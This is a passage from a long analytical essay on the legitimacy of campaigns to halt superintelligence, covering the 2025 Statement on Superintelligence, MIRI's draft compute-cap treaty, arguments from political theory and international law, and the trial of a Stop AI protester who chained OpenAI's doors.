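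A company can answer that, like any other business, it needs no mandate to do something legal. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defended a version of this view in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that developers should be free to release a new technology unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, and that courts can make them pay for any harm. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that liability doesn't help in that case, and that rare but enormous harms are a classic reason for governments to do more than wait for lawsuits.

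The bakery defence therefore fails for a company that takes the risk of extinction seriously, but that doesn't give the advocates any authority. If neither side has a mandate, the decision belongs to people who do, and in the United States those people disagreed with the institute. *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, published by Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, notes that President Trump's science adviser had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. David Sacks, who led the White House's work on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering.

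### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched its second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It sets two conditions for lifting the ban: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in".

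The 2025 statement is narrower than the 2023 letter because it would let ordinary AI development continue. The ban would also last much longer, since it ends when people agree rather than on a set date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, said that the statement "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". It also omits the second condition, public support, which means the ban would still cover a perfectly safe superintelligence if the public didn't want one.

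The signatories came from a very wide range of backgrounds. Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a papal adviser, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. The institute's newsletter adds seven former members of Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that rebroadcast the debate.

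Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures shortly after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 soon after. By July 2026 the total had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

These people didn't all sign for the sake of survival. Tegmark said in the debate that he had talked to many of the first signatories and that their reasons varied widely. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly America's most senior military officer, saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security. Bannon worried about workers living on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. When a journalist asked Tegmark what Bannon had in common with Rice and the faith leaders, he answered, "They're all human." That is true, but a person can sign to protect jobs and think that talk of extinction is nonsense.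 The 2025 signatories agreed on a remedy for different reasons, whereas those who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement shared a fear but disagreed about the remedy. The 2025 signatures are therefore good evidence of support for a prohibition but weak evidence of a shared fear.

The institute also began to speak for people who hadn't signed. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who added that the institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable. His complaint against the companies is fair, but the institute had polled only American adults, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population.

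### Permission to lift the ban but not to impose it

The 2025 statement calls for a ban first and requires the public's agreement only to lift it. To show how much this order matters, the table compares the signatories' rule with the opposite one, under which companies may build until the public strongly demands a halt. The table uses invented percentages and assumes that scientists already agree a superintelligence would be safe.

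| What the public thinks | Signatories' rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% want it built | The ban can end | Building continues |
| 45% want it built, 35% don't, 20% are unsure | The ban stays | Building continues |
| 80% want it stopped | The ban stays | Building stops |

The two rules lead to different outcomes only when the public is divided, but the public could easily stay divided for years over a technology that few people understand. In the middle row, the ban stays in place even though more people want superintelligence than oppose it.

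A ban would presumably begin as a law, so a legislature would have agreed to it on the public's behalf. But a legislature can usually pass a law by a bare majority, and the next legislature can repeal it the same way. The signatories want repeal to be harder than that. Constitutions protect some rights this way, but those rights are usually hard to add too.

The best argument for treating going ahead with superintelligence differently from halting it is that going ahead does something to people and halting mostly doesn't. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but not to leave her alone. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, adds that unless countries develop superintelligence under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. That strengthens the case for asking people first, just as a patient has a stronger claim to be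 asked if the operation might kill her and the cure would go to somebody else.

It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. Tegmark pointed out in the debate that societies invented cars first and added seatbelts and speed limits after people had died. He thinks this was a good way to learn with cars but would be a terrible way to learn with hydrogen bombs, where a single mistake could be one too many, and he puts superintelligence with the bombs. If people halt AI and later find that it was safe, they can lift the ban after losing some years, but nobody could reverse a decision to go ahead if it killed everyone.

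Tegmark's favourite precedent was the approval of medicines, and his example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, not over a hundred thousand in the United States, as he said. Very few were American, because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept refusing to approve the drug. The true history supports him better than his version does, because American law required the company to get approval before selling the drug, and a delay that must have looked fussy in 1961 spared thousands of families.

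### What a halt costs and who could end it

The surgeon comparison works less well for someone who is already dying. Humanity could lift the ban in year ten, but that would not help the woman with two years to live, whom AI might have cured. Nobody would have asked her permission to impose it, either. Tegmark answers that controllable AI tools, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, can deliver most of the benefits in the meantime. He may be right, in which case she would lose little from the ban. But that is a forecast about medicine, and she might reasonably disagree with it.

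The Mindplex essayist belongs to another group the ban would bind. He thinks creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, and writes that "if every voice must be counted, then ours must also be counted". His voice should be counted, but strong buy-in doesn't require unanimity, so a society can count it and still outvote him. He would have a legitimate complaint if the ban began without a vote.

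A halt may also be harder to reverse than its wording suggests. Ball argued that the FDA still judges drugs by their average results in large populations, although scientists now know that cancer can differ greatly from one person to another. The people who run expensive clinical trials have an interest in keeping things that way. A month before the statement appeared, he had told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that his big concern was locking society into a bad arrangement. An agency enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have staff, a budget and some reason to find that the world wasn't ready yet.

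The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. Somebody would have to decide whether scientists employed by AI companies count towards the consensus, whether 70 percent agreement is "broad", whether "public" means Americans or everyone, and whether a poll is enough or people must vote. A government could always keep the ban by judging the buy-in slightly too weak, or end it by commissioning a survey designed to show support. This is a serious gap because the consent condition is the main reason to consider the statement more democratic than what the companies are doing.

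One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, listing fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, cars, television and mobile phones. Probably very few did before people started using them. But most people came to accept cars and phones by buying them, and anyone who disliked phones could go without one, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control. The objection shows that the conditions would be absurd as a general rule for inventions, but the signatories didn't propose such a rule.

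The 2023 letter listed human cloning, changes to inherited human DNA, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics as examples of technologies that societies had stopped. Eugenics is an awkward example because elected legislatures in several countries passed eugenic sterilisation laws in the early twentieth century, with the support of plenty of scientists. Scientific consensus and public buy-in are useful safeguards, but people have met both conditions and still done something terrible.

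### Demanding an end without specifying the means

Ball attacked the statement on X soon after it came out. As Mowshowitz reports the exchange, Ball called it counterproductive and silly, and said any actual policy based on it would "not feel nice to sign". He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. He feared that coordination strong enough to prevent that would require a global organisation "with essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

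Scott Alexander, the blogger who had written about the 2022 forecasting tournament, defended vague statements of values. He argued that people first create common knowledge that many of them care about something, and can then work out specific plans. He doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball may have conceded more here than he intended. He accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", so he could tolerate a demand that leaves out the means. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because he couldn't see how they would do the research. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the promise to win over people like Ball.

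Tegmark then drew an analogy with child labour. He said campaigners were right to say "we should ban child labor" without first defining "child" or "labor", and to leave the details to later lawmakers. Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence is.

The analogy works for the point Tegmark was making. Someone can want an evil to end before she knows how to end it, and signing a petition to say so deprives no one of anything. Ball himself told Robert Wiblin in their 80,000 Hours interview that in a democracy the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government to react to it. A petition seems to be that kind of impulse.

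But Ball is right that the two bans would work very differently. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 kept children under nine out of most textile mills, and Parliament could extend the rule later as it learned what worked. The Act protected British children even if other countries did nothing. A ban on superintelligence that worked in 190 countries and failed in one might protect nobody. The means matter more when partial success is worth so little, so an advocate of such a ban should explain how it would work sooner than the child-labour campaigners needed to.

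When the two men debated in November, Tegmark used a law against child pornography as his example instead, and said that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". Near the start, though, he had said specifically what a law could do without defining superintelligence. It could require companies to convince independent experts that a new system wouldn't help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the American government, much as drug companies have to convince the FDA.

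This answers Ball's complaint that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems. But Ball observed that it is a licensing scheme, not a ban. It also no longer requires the public's consent, so if the experts approved a superintelligence, its maker could release it even if most people opposed it. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, said that the public should have a much stronger say in such decisions, but Tegmark and Russell both explained the statement in ways that gave its consent condition no role.

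Ball sees giving the public a wider say as a danger. He said he wouldn't worry if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to decide unanimously that it wasn't. He did worry that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a beneficial model because it would displace workers. Tegmark agreed that signatories had many different concerns, and suggested starting with one light requirement, that companies show their system won't overthrow the government. But public buy-in is meaningful only if people can withhold it for reasons such as wanting to keep their jobs.

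The replies only partly addressed the worry about a global body. Another participant, whom Mowshowitz calls Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. Tegmark argued that China's leaders would stop their own companies from building something that could overthrow them, so each country might enforce its own ban. National bans are a real alternative to a world authority, but each government would still want to check on the others, and nobody in the exchange said who would do this or what would limit their power.

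No one fully answered Ball's point about research either. He argued that scientists can't learn whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, and would have to build at least large parts of one in a controlled setting. Under a ban, he said, only an officially approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". Simeon thought developers could prove safety before building. Mowshowitz, who is on the same side, thinks nobody can ever prove it, only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Mowshowitz is right, the scientists' consensus would have to be about how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a scientific question.

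Ball, in turn, left Alexander's question largely unanswered. To say that a world body would be worse than doing nothing, he has to compare the two dangers. In the debate he put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments did nothing. Ball later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot because he thinks the concept is unserious. He most fears a tyranny in which a few people control a powerful tool and everyone else depends on them, and he thinks licensing makes this more likely. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to a later essay of his, traces the disagreement to his belief that superintelligence won't be all that powerful, and anyone who shares that belief has good reason to fear a regulator more than AI.

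The signatories don't agree about the means either. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, signed the statement but dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI and would accept one only reluctantly. Mowshowitz expects that a reasonable version of the ban would hardly slow AI development for the next few years. Another signatory, commenting on a copy of his post, wanted to prohibit AGI as well, and someone replied that there probably wouldn't be enough consensus for that. All three endorsed the same two conditions, but a campaigner who wanted to tell a parliament that they support licensing or a world inspectorate would have to ask them first.

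## Draft treaties to cap computing power

In November 2025, a month after the call to prohibit superintelligence, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would do so. Two of MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has fifteen articles with commentary. Its drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presented a shorter paper with the same title at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

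Nobody needs a mandate to publish a draft treaty, because that is only proposing a policy. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, says its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. But states that adopted the treaty would compel people to obey it, including people in countries that hadn't signed. In nearly every clause, the drafters also had to settle a question on which people who want to survive can disagree.

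Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The drafters admit that neither government wants this yet. They suggest working up to it in stages, starting with hotlines and shared information, much like the dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026.

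### Where the cap lies and who is exempt

The drafters measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs while it trains a model.

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Prohibited |

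The cap is low compared with the computing already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low number because setting the cap too high could be fatal and because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing.

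Suppose one person thinks the danger starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and another at 10²⁵. Only the first could accept a cap of 10²⁶, which is a hundred times higher than the drafters' cap. Even if they agreed about the danger, they might want different safety margins, since a wider margin means giving up more medicine and income. The drafters call their numbers guesses. They would let a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, adjust them, but either the United States or China could veto the change.

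The head of that agency could also allow activities above the cap if she considered them safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The same two governments could veto these exemptions. So a patient whose treatment depended on a large medical model would need one official to approve the model and two governments not to object.

An earlier plan set the same cap but had a different exemption. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposed a worldwide limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Andrea Miotti of Control AI and the AI company Conjecture first wrote the plan for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Only a multinational consortium called MAGIC could exceed the limit, in secure facilities, to learn how to control advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a similar moratorium into treaty language. The MIRI draft creates no such consortium, although Scher and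 colleagues say that one might form part of the conditions for ending the halt. Both groups feared extinction, but they disagreed about whether anybody should be allowed to exceed the cap.

### Who inspects and who pays

AI software is easy to copy and hide, so the drafters propose to watch the chips instead. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors could visit. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

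The number 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic pace, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the cap. A small group could therefore escape monitoring fairly easily, but it would struggle to train a prohibited model.

Governments would have 120 days to find and gather all the larger clusters. The drafters' own timetable is less optimistic: monitoring would start on the first day at the biggest data centres, but the smallest covered clusters could take up to two years. Once the chips were in place, inspectors could use cameras, power readings and devices on the chips to check that nobody was training a large model. If they couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

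American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and approve it in writing. The rule would apply to laboratories in Nairobi and São Paulo as well as California, but Kenya and Brazil would have no right to approve runs in the United States.

The treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but the Council would have to agree, so each country could block inspections on its own soil. The drafters expect each to rely on its own spies to catch the other. That may be realistic, but most countries have no intelligence service that could do the same. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could also negotiate gentler monitoring of their own data centres.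 The drafters concede that others might find this unfair.

The Council's members would fund the new agency, but most of the treaty's burden would fall on other people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would hurt the AI industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful technology. The full draft suggests buying chips from their owners or offering them cheap electricity, and it notes that the American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Nobody would compensate patients whose drugs arrived late. Chip owners and patients both want to live, but that shared interest doesn't settle whether it is fair to put the owners first.

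### Limits on research

A cap on computing power would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress at once.

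So the drafters would restrict research too. Governments would have to monitor or prohibit research on more efficient AI chips and research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They could not fund, teach or publish any of the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance AI in general.

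Enforcing this would affect a lot of people. Each country would need an agency with the power to punish researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in restricted fields, track where they now work and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They cite precedents in the law on nuclear secrets and admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

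Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to make a cap last for decades. But a mathematician who wants to survive might still prefer a weaker treaty that left her free to publish, even though it would probably fail sooner. She would be trading some safety for freedom, as people do when they refuse to let the police search every house.

Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their treaty is authoritarian by saying that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reason to prefer their treaty to an unrestrained race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to milder measures, such as licensing large models, that would also limit what those few people could do.

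The drafters also give a reason to hurry. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training and leave everyday use of AI mostly alone. Models have improved much since then. If that judgement no longer holds, inspectors would also have to police what people ask their AI systems to do, and more people would have reason to object.

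### What happens to a state that refuses

A government that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Any member could act against it on "credible evidence" that it was trying to develop superintelligence. Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, or sooner in an emergency, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

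The draft agreement requires such attacks to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain them and say what would end them, and may not use them to take territory or change a government. The drafters argue that states would probably use force in this situation anyway, and that explicit rules deter cheating and reduce abuse. This is a fair point, since a written rule gives other governments a standard to hold an attacker to.

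The definitions are more worrying, because anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. If Brazil stayed outside the treaty and trained a large Portuguese translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, members could treat it as a threat to human life, whatever its scientists intended. The drafters don't want inspectors to have to prove intent, since a dangerous system might also emerge by accident. But the presumption would expose countries to attack even if they had never agreed to it.

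The Council would review each attack afterwards. Because it acts by consensus, it could not find against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

The drafters don't need every country to join. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to a military alliance between former rivals who face a common enemy. MIRI has also argued that a coalition controlling the advanced chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could stop everyone else. This is a serious answer to the objection that one holdout would ruin the plan. But it also weakens any claim that the treaty rests on humanity's consent, because the coalition could succeed while many countries still refused.

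Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. To justify using force against such states, the drafters therefore appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one, so they argue that the speed and scale of the danger justify striking first. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but the fact that those states struck first doesn't show that they were entitled to.

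### The objection of states without frontier AI

Countries that have never built leading AI systems have reason to distrust a treaty run by the United States and China, the two that have. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the treaty, American and Chinese companies could keep running theirs and selling access to them, while nobody in India or Nigeria could train a comparable one. A halt adopted as an emergency measure could leave the same few companies in control of the world's AI for decades.

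The other clauses would make it hard to catch up. A member would need the Council's unanimous approval to import chip-making equipment, and the Council would consider whether that member might later leave. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year, and it could amend the treaty by itself. Other members could only recommend changes. A member that disliked an amendment could leave after a year's notice, once it had given up or disabled its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Members could still attack it later if they believed it was building superintelligence.

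Taiwan's position would be even odder, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but most governments don't recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then accept inspections of its most important industry without the veto over the rules that China would have.

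The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the drafters often cite, is also unequal, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. But it recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and any amendment needs the support of a majority of all members. The five also promised to negotiate about disarmament. More than fifty years later they still have their weapons, which is one reason other countries might want firmer promises this time. The drafters say their Council copies the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's member states elect most of that board's 35 members.

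The objection doesn't show that these countries would be better off without a treaty. The cap would also bind American and Chinese laboratories, and the United States would give up its lead. Without a treaty, China or the United States might build a superintelligence and, if it could control it, shut everyone else out permanently. India could reasonably prefer being held back along with the leaders to losing a race against them. Its complaint is about the treaty's terms, above all who decides when the halt ends.

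The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after scientists have solved alignment problems reliably for years and there is strong protection against misuse. They add that world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. They cite the 2025 statement but omit its condition of public support from their own list. With the Council in charge, two governments would decide when to lift the restrictions, and their companies would start again with the most chips and experience.

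The drafters answer that the Council's membership can grow. They expect it to admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but keep it small at first so that it can change the rules quickly. In the meantime, the Council could invite selected governments to its discussions. Every treaty member would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research and could attend a review conference every three years. Other countries could therefore express their views, but the Council's members would keep their vetoes.

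Admitting states by leverage would favour countries such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Kenya has no such company. The all-affected principle gives Kenya a claim to a say because of the danger its people face, which is as great as the danger to the Dutch.

The drafters propose to share AI's benefits by letting members buy AI chips, with approval as the default, and use them to run existing models. In an appendix on how negotiations might develop, they also mention pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes. For many poorer countries, affordable access to good models might be worth more than the right to train one. But the appendix describes a hypothetical path, and none of the fifteen articles sets a quantity, a price or a right to a share. Scher and colleagues are more definite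 about economic sanctions, which they list among the tools for getting reluctant states to join.

The drafters could fix much of this without raising the cap. For example, the treaty could let members elect some of the Council or guarantee each country a share of the permitted computing power. The drafters want a small Council because a slower, more divided one might react badly in a crisis, so governments would have to decide how much speed to give up for fairness.

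### Whether safety can outrank democratic procedure

Some people would say that this attention to consent is misplaced in an emergency. The political theorist Ross Mittiga developed the argument most fully in a 2022 article, *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*. He argues that a government's legitimacy has two parts. The foundational part is its ability to keep people safe, and the other is things like democratic procedure and individual rights. Usually a government can provide both. When it can't, Mittiga thinks safety may come first, because people who aren't safe can't make much use of their other rights. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when democracies stopped people from travelling and meeting.

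An advocate of the treaty could use Mittiga's argument. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no democracy would survive it, so a government that let companies build it would be failing at its most basic task. This argument gives a better explanation than the shared-survival argument of why a state might sometimes compel people without asking them first.

Critics of this kind of reasoning doubt that unaccountable power would deliver the promised safety. In 2015 the philosopher Dan Shahar responded to earlier writers who wanted to free governments from democratic limits to protect the environment. He argued that their proposals would be unattractive even if they were right about the danger. Voters' power to remove a government also helps keep them safe from it. A government that used an AI emergency to track researchers might later use the same records against journalists.

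AI fits Mittiga's argument less well than the pandemic did. In 2020 hospitals were filling up and governments could count the dead, whereas experts still disagree widely about the risk from AI. Lockdowns lasted weeks or months at a time, but the treaty might last for decades, long enough to hold many elections and ask people what they want. A short halt while a legislature debated would be much easier to defend on Mittiga's grounds.

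His argument also concerns a government's relationship to the people it protects. The American government may have a duty to keep Americans safe, but this doesn't make it the legitimate government of Brazilians. To close a laboratory in São Paulo, it would need some other authority, such as Brazil's agreement or a Security Council decision.

Mittiga finds his own conclusion unsettling and uses it to argue for acting early, before a crisis leaves only authoritarian solutions. The drafters similarly argue that if research continues until an ordinary home computer can train a dangerous model, monitoring data centres will no longer be enough, and they say that monitoring people's own machines would certainly not be morally desirable. An advocate who accepts both arguments should want governments to ask for consent now, while the measures they need are still mild enough for people to agree to.

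### Whether international law already requires a response

The law might offer a way around the problem of consent if states have already promised to act, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Druzin signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. He and his co-authors treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. It holds that where harm might be serious and irreversible, governments shouldn't delay protective measures because the science is uncertain. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must take steps to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large it is.

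If they are right, an advocate who asks her government to regulate AI is only asking it to keep its word, and she needs no mandate for that. The argument is also a possible reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because under the precautionary principle a government can't justify doing nothing on the grounds that risk estimates are unreliable.

The legal foundations are less firm than the conclusion suggests. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law, which is supposed to bind everyone. The main treaty protecting the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Of the two countries that matter most here, the United States has ratified it, but China has only signed it and so has not fully accepted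 its obligations.

A government with a clear duty to act could still choose how to try to meet it, whether by licensing large models, paying for safety research, capping computing power or negotiating with China. The woman with two years left also has a right to life, and her death would be as irreversible for her as extinction would be for everyone. She could ask why precaution should count against the AI that might cure her and not against the ban that would delay it. A court would then have to weigh one danger to life against another. It might well give more weight to extinction, which is far larger, but the duty to protect life doesn't determine how much delay is too much.

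The argument does not support the clause on military force. A duty to protect people at home does not justify bombing a data centre abroad, and people living near it also have a right to life.

### Force in the name of humanity

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt distrusted anyone who fought in humanity's name. In *The Concept of the Political*, published as a book in 1932, he adapted a line from the French anarchist Proudhon, "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." Schmitt argued that humanity as a whole can't wage war because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet. A state that claims to fight for humanity is using a word that belongs to everyone against a particular opponent. This makes the opponent seem to stand outside humanity, which can make the war crueller. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its government, which committed atrocities without claiming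 to act for humanity.

Parts of the draft treaty would have confirmed his suspicions. States that don't join would lose access to AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". In a footnote, the drafters suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. A government could use this language to justify acting against a rival's growing AI industry.

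An advocate might reply that superintelligence is the exception Schmitt allowed for, since a hostile machine would be an enemy of all humanity. But the treaty permits attacks before such a machine exists, and those in the data centre would be human. They might have families who want to survive as much as anyone does, and believe their work is safe.

Schmitt's remark is a reason to ask who gains from an attack and who can check the attacker's story, even if the attacker is entirely sincere. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that every appeal to humanity is dishonest. The successful campaign to eradicate smallpox appealed to everyone's interest. A government that refuses inspections in the name of sovereignty may also be cheating.

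The draft meets part of this test by making attackers publish their reasons and forbidding them to keep territory, but it has no judge independent of the United States and China. An international court could review attacks afterward and hear the attacked country's case, without slowing the response to a real emergency.

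## The trial over the OpenAI blockade

No government has adopted a treaty like these, and some campaigners have tried to stop AI companies directly. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small protest group from the San Francisco Bay Area, chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, argued at her trial that the blockade was necessary because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Since people can't ignore a locked door as they can a warning or a petition, her case tests whether a shared interest in survival can justify compelling others, which is the last of the four acts, the first being a warning.

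### The blockade and the sentence

The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Guido Reichstadter, another member, told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the door handles.

OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. This account comes from the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of the verdict, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026).

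Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. She and two co-defendants readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors, and they told KQED they were going to court to raise awareness of their cause. She was the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but that the court quashed the subpoena.

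On 9 June 2026 the District Attorney announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She went to jail on 14 August.

Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, but each day she served counted as two, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, explained in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. That is why Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* gives the sentence as two weeks, while International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* refers to a seven-day jail term. Kaufmyn also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service.

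Reports also differ on the charge of interfering with a business. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that the judge, Michael Begert, had dismissed it "because of first amendment issues". International Business Times UK still listed the charge in August, relying on the District Attorney's account of the verdict. A judge can dismiss a count after a jury has convicted on it, so both reports may be accurate. If they are, three convictions remain, including the one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. Gazetteer SF cites only Mishaan for the dismissal, not a court order.

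Kaufmyn may be the first person to serve a sentence for protesting against AI. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail in December 2025, after allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

### What she had to prove

Judges in California explain the necessity defence to juries using a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant must show that each of six things is more likely true than not:

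1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

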